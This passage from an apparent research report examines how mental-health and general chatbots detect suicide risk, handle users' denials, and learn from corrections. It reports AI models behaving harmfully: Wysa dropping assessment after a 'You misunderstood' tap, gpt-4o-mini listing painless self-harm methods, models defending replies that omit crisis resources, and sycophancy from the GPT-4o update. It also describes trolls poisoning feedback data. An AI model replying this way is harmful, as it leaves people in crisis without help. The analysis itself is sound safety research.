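Many people who die by suicide denied having suicidal thoughts when last asked, so clinicians don't assume that everyone in danger will admit it. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression*, which describes the design of an AI system for people with depression, makes the same point about direct questions from a chatbot. It suggests that the system can also look for risk factors in what patients say about their medical history, such as painful illness, bad sleep or earlier self-harm. These don't depend on the patient's willingness to discuss suicide, but they're very common,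 and most people who sleep badly are in no danger. The system has reason to pay more attention when it finds risk factors, but they're a poor basis for contradicting someone who denies suicidal thoughts.

Some people deny suicidal thoughts because they are ashamed, or fear that they will end up in hospital or that their family will find out. Others want to see whether anyone will ask again. Even a truthful answer can be out of date within days, because suicidal thoughts come and go.

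*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a 2026 study of adults using a generative mental-health chatbot, gives some idea of what a single round of questions misses. Of 650 participants with clinical symptoms, 133 screened positive for suicide risk. Over the next 30 days, 39 of the other 517, about one in 13, set off an alert through their messages to the chatbot or new answers to a depression questionnaire, bringing the number of participants with at least one alert to 172.

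Some of those 39 people may have got worse after the first questions, and some of the alerts may have been false, so the figure doesn't measure the rate of denial and can't replace the 30% in the example. It does show that a reassuring answer soon goes out of date, and that continued monitoring can find people whom the first questions missed.

In tests, the chatbot Wysa accepted denials of a crisis far too easily. For *AI Mental Health Apps*, Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford to test five products, including the version of Wysa that anyone can download. When a tester expressed suicidal intent or described self-harm, Wysa offered several options to establish whether the crisis was real, including "You misunderstood". When testers chose that option, the app didn't assess them further and let the conversation move to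 another topic.

Common Sense Media compares this with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard set of questions for clinicians. The scale separates passive thoughts of death from active thoughts of suicide, and covers plans, intentions, access to means and recent behaviour. Someone who denies wanting to die tonight may still admit to having collected pills, but a single button gives them no chance to do so.

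In its full assessment, Common Sense Media (2026) deliberately tested for this weakness with scenarios in which a user disclosed something and then took it back. Testers posing as a teenager used a single Wysa account between January and April 2026, which is enough to establish that the exit existed but not how many people in danger use it. Common Sense Media also claims that the app kept no record of the worrying statement. The testers could see that the app behaved as if it had no record, which is what matters to the user, but they couldn't see everything the company stores.

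The button still solves a real problem, because people need a quick way to say that the detector was wrong. It would have helped Tessa's user, who was trapped in a loop after an innocent remark. But people who are in crisis can use the same button to dismiss a correct detection.

### Letting a "no" soften the reply without ending the watch

As with a denial of sadness, the chatbot can accept the user's answer in its reply while continuing to look for signs of danger. If the user says "No, nothing like that, I'm just worn out", it could thank them for answering, mention once that a helpline is available if things change, and go back to talking about their long week. Most people who set off the detector are telling the truth when they deny a crisis, and they should be able to continue their conversation.

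Some help should be available no matter how users answer when asked to confirm a crisis. Wysa has an SOS button, and Woebot shows its list of emergency contacts to anyone who types "SOS". Someone who isn't ready to say "yes" to a machine can still use these features. But they require the user to act, so they can't replace monitoring conversations for signs of a crisis.

After a user denies a detected crisis, the chatbot can keep watch by lowering its threshold for asking again. For example, a chatbot that normally asks about suicide when the detector's probability exceeds 0.10 could ask at 0.05 for the next two weeks. If the user then writes that they have been giving their things away, the chatbot will be more likely to ask than it would have been without the earlier detection. The lower threshold should expire so that one sentence doesn't keep a user under suspicion for years.

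When the chatbot asks again, it should ask a different question. Common Sense Media recommends follow-up questions when someone discloses suicidal behaviour and then denies it. The chatbot could ask what the user meant, or whether they had ever felt that way before. In the invented example, suppose that after a follow-up question, users disclose a crisis in a third of the 27 hidden cases (9) and mistakenly confirm one in 2% of the 485 harmless cases (about 10).

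| | After one question | After a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Crises caught | 63 | 72 |
| Crises missed | 37 | 28 |
| False alarms | About 10 | About 20 |
| Precision | 86% | 78% |

The follow-up recovers nine crises and adds only about ten false alarms, but it requires asking 512 people a second question when nearly all of them have already answered truthfully. A direct statement of intent warrants an immediate follow-up. After an ambiguous phrase such as "hurting myself", it would usually be better to wait for another sign.

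None of this works if the system has no memory. Kang and Hong's chatbot protects users' privacy by storing no conversations and treating every session as new. That is a respectable choice, but if a user denies being in crisis, monitoring ends as soon as they close the page. Common Sense Media found that users of the consumer apps it tested could likewise disclose suicidal thoughts, then open a new chat and start afresh. Wysa even lost track of a safety plan that a tester had made earlier the same day. A compromise would be to store only a record that the detector fired, with the date and the user's answer, and to tell the user about it. Even that record is sensitive health information, and some people will reasonably refuse to have it stored.

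Another option is to have trained staff review the detections that users denied. In the invented example, there are 512 of these per 10,000 conversations, which would take about 17 hours to read at two minutes each. Staff would find one real crisis in every 19 cases. That may be too much work for a free app with millions of users, but a school or a hospital could afford the staff time.

Alongside, a chatbot that schools provide for their pupils, alerts school staff when it detects a serious risk. It takes the pupil through a fixed series of questions, explains that the counsellor will see those answers but not the earlier conversation, and asks whether the pupil wants to add a message. When Common Sense Media's testers simulated crises, a person contacted the supposed guardian within 15 minutes. But the system labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a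 busy counsellor might never have opened it.

Telling users about such alerts may also change their answers. In *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*, people with experience of eating disorders wanted the chatbot to explain at the start that it would pass on any risk it identified. Users deserve to know this, but a teenager who knows that "yes" means a call to their parents has one more reason to say "no". If the warning raised the share of denials among people in crisis from 30% to 50%, missed crises in the invented example would rise from 37 to 55. Hiding the alerts would work only until users found out and told others. A developer can reduce the conflict by giving users some choice about whom to contact and by making a "yes" lead to something they want.

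Like corrections of ordinary moods, denials are risky as training labels. If a developer recorded every denial in the example as a false alarm, 95% of the labels would be right, but the other 5% would include 30% of the crises the detector had caught. A detector trained on those labels might not ask similar users whether they are in crisis.

### Detected distress in general chatbots

General assistants such as ChatGPT face the same problem with far more users, most of whom came for something else. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which McBain and colleagues asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Experts had graded the questions by risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions directly, but across the review's studies, chatbots did worst at intermediate risk levels,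 where people's words are more ambiguous and asking the user would help most. In another of those studies, Lauderdale and colleagues found that chatbots rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high. GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran described to it, regardless of risk.

Those models are now old. Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had recently improved at handling explicit statements about suicide and self-harm, but still rated them unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health because they missed many other conditions. Better replies to explicit statements don't help users whose distress the model doesn't detect. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, another 2026 review, cites research in which chatbots sometimes gave crisis resources to people at lower risk and missed more obvious cases of high risk.

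In August 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring ways for teenagers to name a trusted contact for emergencies. In September, it introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. If the system detects that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, trained staff review the case and can alert a parent who has linked their account. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be mistaken but argued that a false alarm was better than silence. That autumn, it also began routing some sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before replying.

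These measures need different amounts of confirmation. The main harm of routing a harmless message to a more careful model is a slower or stiffer answer, so the system can do it without asking. If the user finds the new tone irritating and says so, the model can adjust its reply while the system keeps the extra care in place.

An alert to a parent is much harder to undo. A teenager can tell ChatGPT that it misunderstood a song lyric or a joke, but the parent may already have read the alert by then. In OpenAI's arrangement, the staff member checks the detector's result, and the teenager does not. This prevents a frightened teenager from cancelling a justified alert, but the teenager, who knows most about what the words meant, may have no say before the alert goes out.

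Some teenagers would be in more danger if the company contacted a parent, for instance if the parent was the cause of the distress. Sonar is a text service for young people in which trained adult coaches write every message with help from AI. Common Sense Media reports that the coach can decide that contacting a parent would be inappropriate, and that in its tests the coach told the young person about the call while staying in the conversation. This lets the young person object, and the coach can believe what they say about the parent even while doubting that they are safe. The approach requires a coach in every conversation, and at busy times one coach may have 30 or more conversations open within an hour.

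## Whether correction reduces irrelevant or harmful replies

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether correcting an agent's emotional inferences reduces harmful replies. Such a test would give some users an agent that asks about its inferences and uses the answers, give other users the same agent without that step, and compare how often the two reply harmfully. Searches of preprints, medical journals, company reports and news coverage up to October 2026 turned up no such study, but they weren't a systematic review, and a company could have run the comparison without publishing it. The available evidence is indirect, and some kinds are much more informative than others.

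### Five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

| Evidence | What an improvement shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | The system predicts emotion labels better | The agent may write the same reply anyway |
| Users' ratings | Users like the replies more | People can like flattery, and rarely notice a missed signal |
| Relevance of later replies | The agent responds to what the user said | A relevant reply can still be dangerous |
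| Independently judged harm | Experts consider fewer replies unsafe | Experts see the text but not what happened to the user |
| Clinical outcome | Users come to less harm | Serious harm is rare and has many other causes |

Most of the evidence on corrections is in the first row, including WISE's gains from simulated corrections. Ratings rank higher because they at least concern the reply, although training on them can make an agent sycophantic. EmoLoop was rated better than a version that ignored emotion. That comparison is close to the right design, but EmoLoop's users could not correct the emotions it inferred. Tessa's developers revised its replies after reading transcripts but had no data on whether users were better off.

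The most practical outcome to measure is whether independent raters judge replies to be harmful. Clinical outcomes matter more, but events such as suicide attempts are so rare that a study would need a very large number of participants to detect a change.

Researchers also lack a baseline for how often harmful replies occur. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a blog post, describes a review published that August in *npj Digital Medicine*. The reviewers found 119 papers on the mental-health harms of chatbots and catalogued 22 types of harm, but concluded that it's still unclear how common problems such as sycophancy are or how they affect users.

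### Chatbots that learned from their users

Facebook (later Meta) ran a series of experiments on chatbots that kept learning after release, testing whether users' corrections made later replies more relevant. The chatbots didn't infer emotions, but these experiments are the closest thing to a tested correction loop.

Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a small-talk chatbot that estimated from each message whether the user was satisfied. If the user seemed satisfied, the chatbot continued the conversation and saved the message as an example of how people talk. If the user seemed dissatisfied ("What are you talking about?"), it apologised, asked what it should have said, and saved the answer. The researchers retrained the chatbot on 60,000 examples of each kind and tested how often it could pick a person's real reply out of 20 candidates.

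| Original training examples | Accuracy without the new examples | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.3% | 39.7% |
| 131,000 | 44.7% | 46.3% |

Feedback helped the poorly trained chatbot a lot and the well-trained one very little. Current language models start with far more training than either, so the well-trained chatbot's result is probably the better guide to how much they would gain from this kind of feedback. 20,000 answers to the chatbot's question helped about as much as 60,000 ordinary messages.

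The chatbot's uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes. The best F1 for detecting mistakes from uncertainty was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.84 for a classifier that used the user's reaction. This is a problem for the earlier rule on when to ask, which relies on the agent's uncertainty. Uncertainty predicted mistakes poorly partly because small talk allows many good replies, so a chatbot can be unsure which to choose without being about to make a mistake. It may be a better guide for an emotion classifier that chooses among a few categories. The user's reaction comes too late to prevent a dangerous first reply.

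In Hancock and colleagues' experiment, after the user explained what the chatbot should have said, the chatbot cleared its history and asked for a new topic. Any benefit therefore went to later users, and the experiment didn't test whether a correction repairs the current conversation. The researchers also trained the chatbot on its own replies that seemed to satisfy people. Accuracy fell from 44.7% to 40.4%, which supports the earlier warning against treating a user's silence as confirmation.

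Meta then put a much larger chatbot on a public website and planned to keep training it on what users said, as Shuster, Xu and colleagues describe in *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Users could mark any reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and say why they disliked it. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022) compared ways of using such feedback and found that retraining on earlier rounds of it improved results further, and that feedback on small models also helped much larger ones.

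In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used the public conversations to train BlenderBot 3's successor, BlenderBot 3x. Its replies were good 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, so bad replies fell from 14.7% to 5.6%. Since "bad" included off-topic and nonsensical replies, this is the best evidence that learning from users can reduce irrelevant ones. Xu and colleagues also report that the new model replied more safely in challenging situations.

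The result has two weaknesses as evidence for user correction. The reward model learned from paid crowdworkers' judgements as well as users' feedback, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from users. Also, an "inappropriate" reply generally meant a rude or offensive one, which is a different problem from a reply that misreads distress, such as wishing a suicidal person a restful weekend.

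The users' feedback was informative but noisy. Crowdworkers considered 82.5% of the unflagged replies good, compared with 45.8% of those that users had flagged as inappropriate. Some of these users may have been careless or hostile, but the crowdworkers were outsiders and may have missed what was wrong.

Users flagged only about one in 15 of the chatbot's bad replies. Crowdworkers considered 16.9% of all its messages bad. Users flagged about 2.2% of its messages, and crowdworkers agreed that about half of those were bad.

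About 30% of the people who talked to BlenderBot 3 tried to provoke it or sent it abuse. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested how much such users could damage a classifier that detects offensive messages. When half the users in the simulated training data were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the classifier's error rate rose from 4% to 31%.

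The best defence tested against trolls compared each user's labels with the predictions of a model trained on other data. It discarded all labels from users who disagreed with the model too often, then any remaining labels that disagreed with it. This cut the error rate to 12%. But against trolls who sent only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe, the filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28%. Even against ordinary trolls, only 54% of the examples it removed came from trolls. Like caps and majority votes, such a filter could discard honest corrections from people who express emotions unusually.

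BlenderBot 3x shows that learning from users can make replies more relevant. But the withdrawn GPT-4o update, probably the best-known recent successor to this work, shows that more feedback doesn't guarantee safer replies.

### Clinicians' judgements instead of users' corrections

OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, describes changes to how the chatbot responds to psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on it. OpenAI described good and bad replies, consulted more than 170 clinicians, and trained its model to follow the resulting guidelines. Clinicians wrote ideal answers and rated the chatbot's replies. The changes didn't depend on users telling ChatGPT that it had misread them.

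OpenAI estimates that replies that fell short of its standards became 65 to 80% less common. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. These expert judgements of replies are much stronger evidence than classifier accuracy or users' ratings. But OpenAI set the standards and evaluated its own product, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

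In an independent study, *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) found that gpt-5-nano, a small relative of GPT-5, gave harmful replies less often than the older gpt-4o-mini, which they consider consistent with OpenAI's claims. However, OpenAI released gpt-5-nano in August 2025, so the comparison supports a general improvement between model generations but can't confirm the effect of the October changes.

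Developers can also reduce harmful replies by having clinicians help improve the agent, which works even for users who never notice or report a mistake. User correction may still help, but a fair test should add it to an agent that clinicians have already helped to improve, because almost any change to a weak agent would look valuable.

### How much harm begins with a misreading

Correcting an inferred emotion can prevent harm only if the wrong inference would have caused it. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 language models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. They also wrote a weighted checklist of what a good reply to each conversation should do, usually starting from a language model's draft. Three language models then judged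 which items each reply satisfied.

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted items, and the median model met 71.4%. The models were better at avoiding bad behaviour than at taking useful action.

| Part of the checklist | Median model | Best model on this part |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
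| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Practical resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |

Rein and colleagues then looked only at conversations in which a model satisfied every item about recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of these, the model's reply still lacked at least one resource the clinicians had specified, such as a particular crisis service or a safety step.

The researchers examined 200 of the conversations with these replies and found that 94.5% pointed the user to some form of human help and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. The 5.5% that offered no human help at any point amount to about 2% of all the conversations in which the model had recognised the crisis. The replies usually fell short because their advice was incomplete or generic.

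As with Wysa's grounding exercise, a confirmation question wouldn't fix this, because the agent has already recognised the crisis.

Another experiment in the same study suggests why models leave things out. Researchers showed each of 22 models its own reply alongside one that satisfied a checklist item it had missed. When told what the item was, the model could usually identify the reply that satisfied it, but when asked only which reply was better, it often chose its own. Cases in which a model could identify the reply that satisfied the item but didn't prefer it accounted for 85% of the lost checklist weight, while cases in which it couldn't tell the replies apart accounted for 4%. On practical resources, 39% of the models' explanations described leaving the item out as correct. The models' judgments about what to say to a suicidal person differ from the clinicians', and correcting an emotion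 label wouldn't resolve that difference.

Misreading still matters, especially for weaker models. Across all 25 models, replies satisfied every recognition item in about 68% of the conversations where the researchers could measure this. The weakest model did so in about 15%. The clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to name the user's distress or can show recognition in another way, so not all the remaining conversations were misreadings. Rein and colleagues don't report how often models left out resources when they hadn't fully recognised the crisis, so their figures don't show what share of failures misreading caused.

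Their study has other limits. Longer replies tended to satisfy more items, and adjusting for length moved the leading model from first place to seventh. The scores were only weakly related to clinicians' overall judgement of a reply. The simulated users followed fixed scripts, so they couldn't react when a model misread them.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues counted harmful replies rather than missing items. They took 2,044 messages from public collections of mental-health conversations and had gpt-4o-mini sort them into "no crisis" or six kinds of crisis: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. Five models answered each message three times, and gpt-4o-mini scored every answer from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

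| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 0.26% | No more than 1.2% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| llama-4-scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| grok-4-fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall rates look low partly because 60% of the messages involved no crisis. For messages about suicidal thoughts, the rate was 0.35% for gpt-5-nano and 6.40% for grok-4-fast. Small differences between models may not be meaningful, because the judge's scores were within one point of human experts' scores only 84% of the time, compared with 95% between two experts. All five models are old or small by the standards of late 2026.

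All the models had trouble with indirect requests. When one person asked whether they could hurt themselves without feeling pain, gpt-4o-mini replied with a matter-of-fact list of explanations, including intoxication. Yet it had labelled this as self-harm when the researchers asked it to classify the message.

A confirmation step might well have helped here. An agent that ran the classifier and then asked whether the user was thinking of hurting themselves would at least have paused before answering. But most of that benefit would come from running the classifier and acting on the result, and the agent could have offered support without asking the user to confirm anything.

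In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes still struggled with less clear-cut requests, such as creative writing about suicide. In Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, says that models aren't good at detecting distress behind such tasks and help with them anyway. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that in tests by the company mpathic, chatbots did fairly well when the risk was explicit but missed subtle signs, particularly in conversations about eating disorders.

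Misreadings account for more of the harm when users express distress indirectly. Current models mostly understand a user who says they want to die, and the harm comes from the help they then offer. If the user instead asks for help with a farewell letter and calls it fiction, the main problem is that the model misses the distress. But a model that detects no distress has no inference to show the user, so it never asks for a correction.

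### How much harm a correction can prevent

A correction prevents an unsafe reply only if several things happen in turn. The share of unsafe replies that a loop prevents within a conversation is

$$R = m \times s \times c \times e$$

where

- $m$ is the share of unsafe replies that a misreading causes;
- $s$ is the share of those misreadings that the agent shows to the user;
- $c$ is the share of the misreadings shown that the user corrects;
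- $e$ is the share of those corrections that make the reply safe.

Suppose 40 of 100 unsafe replies come from a misread emotion. The agent shows the user half of those misreadings (20), the user corrects half of the ones shown (10), and 80% of the corrections make the reply safe (8). Correction has then prevented 8% of the unsafe replies, although none of the steps looks especially bad.

Improving a single step doesn't help much. If every correction made the reply safe, the share of unsafe replies that correction prevents would rise only to 10%. If the agent also showed every misreading and users corrected them all, the share would reach 40%. The other 60% of unsafe replies would remain because they are unrelated to misreading.

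The values are invented, but BlenderBot 3 gives some idea of how low $c$ can be. Its users could flag any reply, but they flagged only about one in 15 bad ones. With $s$ at 1, $c$ at 0.07 and the other values unchanged, the loop would prevent about 2% of unsafe replies. A direct question would presumably get more answers than an optional thumbs-down button, but nobody has measured how many more.

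The formula also leaves out the harm a correction loop can cause. If 2% of conversations contain an unsafe reply, preventing 8% of these lowers the rate to 1.84%, or 16 fewer such conversations in every 10,000. In the earlier example of a chatbot that asked users to confirm a crisis, false denials made it drop 27 real crises per 10,000 conversations. A chatbot with both effects would do more harm than good, even though most of the corrections it received were true.

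Retraining could prevent more harm than the formula allows, because it also affects users who never correct anything. BlenderBot 3x produced 62% fewer bad replies than its predecessor, even though users had flagged few of the earlier model's bad replies. But any mistaken corrections used in retraining also affect all users.

### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would randomly assign people to an agent with the correction loop or to the same agent without it. A third group could have an agent that asks a neutral question, such as whether the user prefers short replies. Comparing this group with the correction-loop group would separate the benefit of using the correction from the effect of being asked a question. Everyone would need access to crisis help, and an independent committee should be able to stop the trial if one group appeared to be in more danger.

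Clinicians would judge whether each reply was unsafe without knowing which agent wrote it. A confirmation question in the transcript would reveal the agent, so the researchers could remove the question and the user's answer, and show the clinicians only the original message, the reply that followed and a description of the user's actual state. That description should come from an interview soon after the conversation, conducted by somebody who hasn't seen what the agent inferred. Interviewing everyone would be expensive, so the researchers could limit interviews to all the users whom a silent detector flagged and a random sample of the rest.

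In the trial, the researchers should count missed signals and false alarms separately, since total errors can fall even as missed crises rise. They should also record why each reply was unsafe, so they can measure $m$ instead of guessing it.

For the usual standards of 80% power and 5% two-sided significance, the number of conversations needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

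where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of conversations with an unsafe reply in the two groups. Power is the chance that the trial detects a difference of this size if it exists.

| Unsafe without the loop | Unsafe with the loop | Conversations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.5% | About 10,800 |
| 2% | 1.84% | About 115,000 |
| 20% | 18.4% | About 9,500 |

A trial with 2,300 conversations per group could detect a loop that halved unsafe replies, but it would very probably miss the 8% reduction in the invented example (third row). The last row has the same 8% reduction in conversations that are ten times as likely to go wrong, so researchers could save a lot of work by concentrating on difficult conversations.

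These numbers assume that the conversations are independent, which they aren't if the same person contributes several. If each user has five conversations and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, from about 2,300 to about 3,200 conversations, or roughly 650 users per group. The researchers should assign each user to one agent throughout, since someone who has learned to expect the question may behave differently when the agent doesn't ask it.

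Measuring how often the agent misses a crisis would require a larger trial or a different group of participants. If 1% of conversations involve a crisis, 2,300 conversations contain about 23. Detecting a rise in missed crises from 10% to 15% would take about 680 crises, or about 68,000 ordinary conversations, in each group. Recruiting people already receiving care for suicidal thoughts would reduce that number considerably, and their clinicians could step in when the agent got something wrong. Researchers could first test the correction loop on simulated users, including some who falsely deny being in danger, and abandon any version that accepts these denials too readily.
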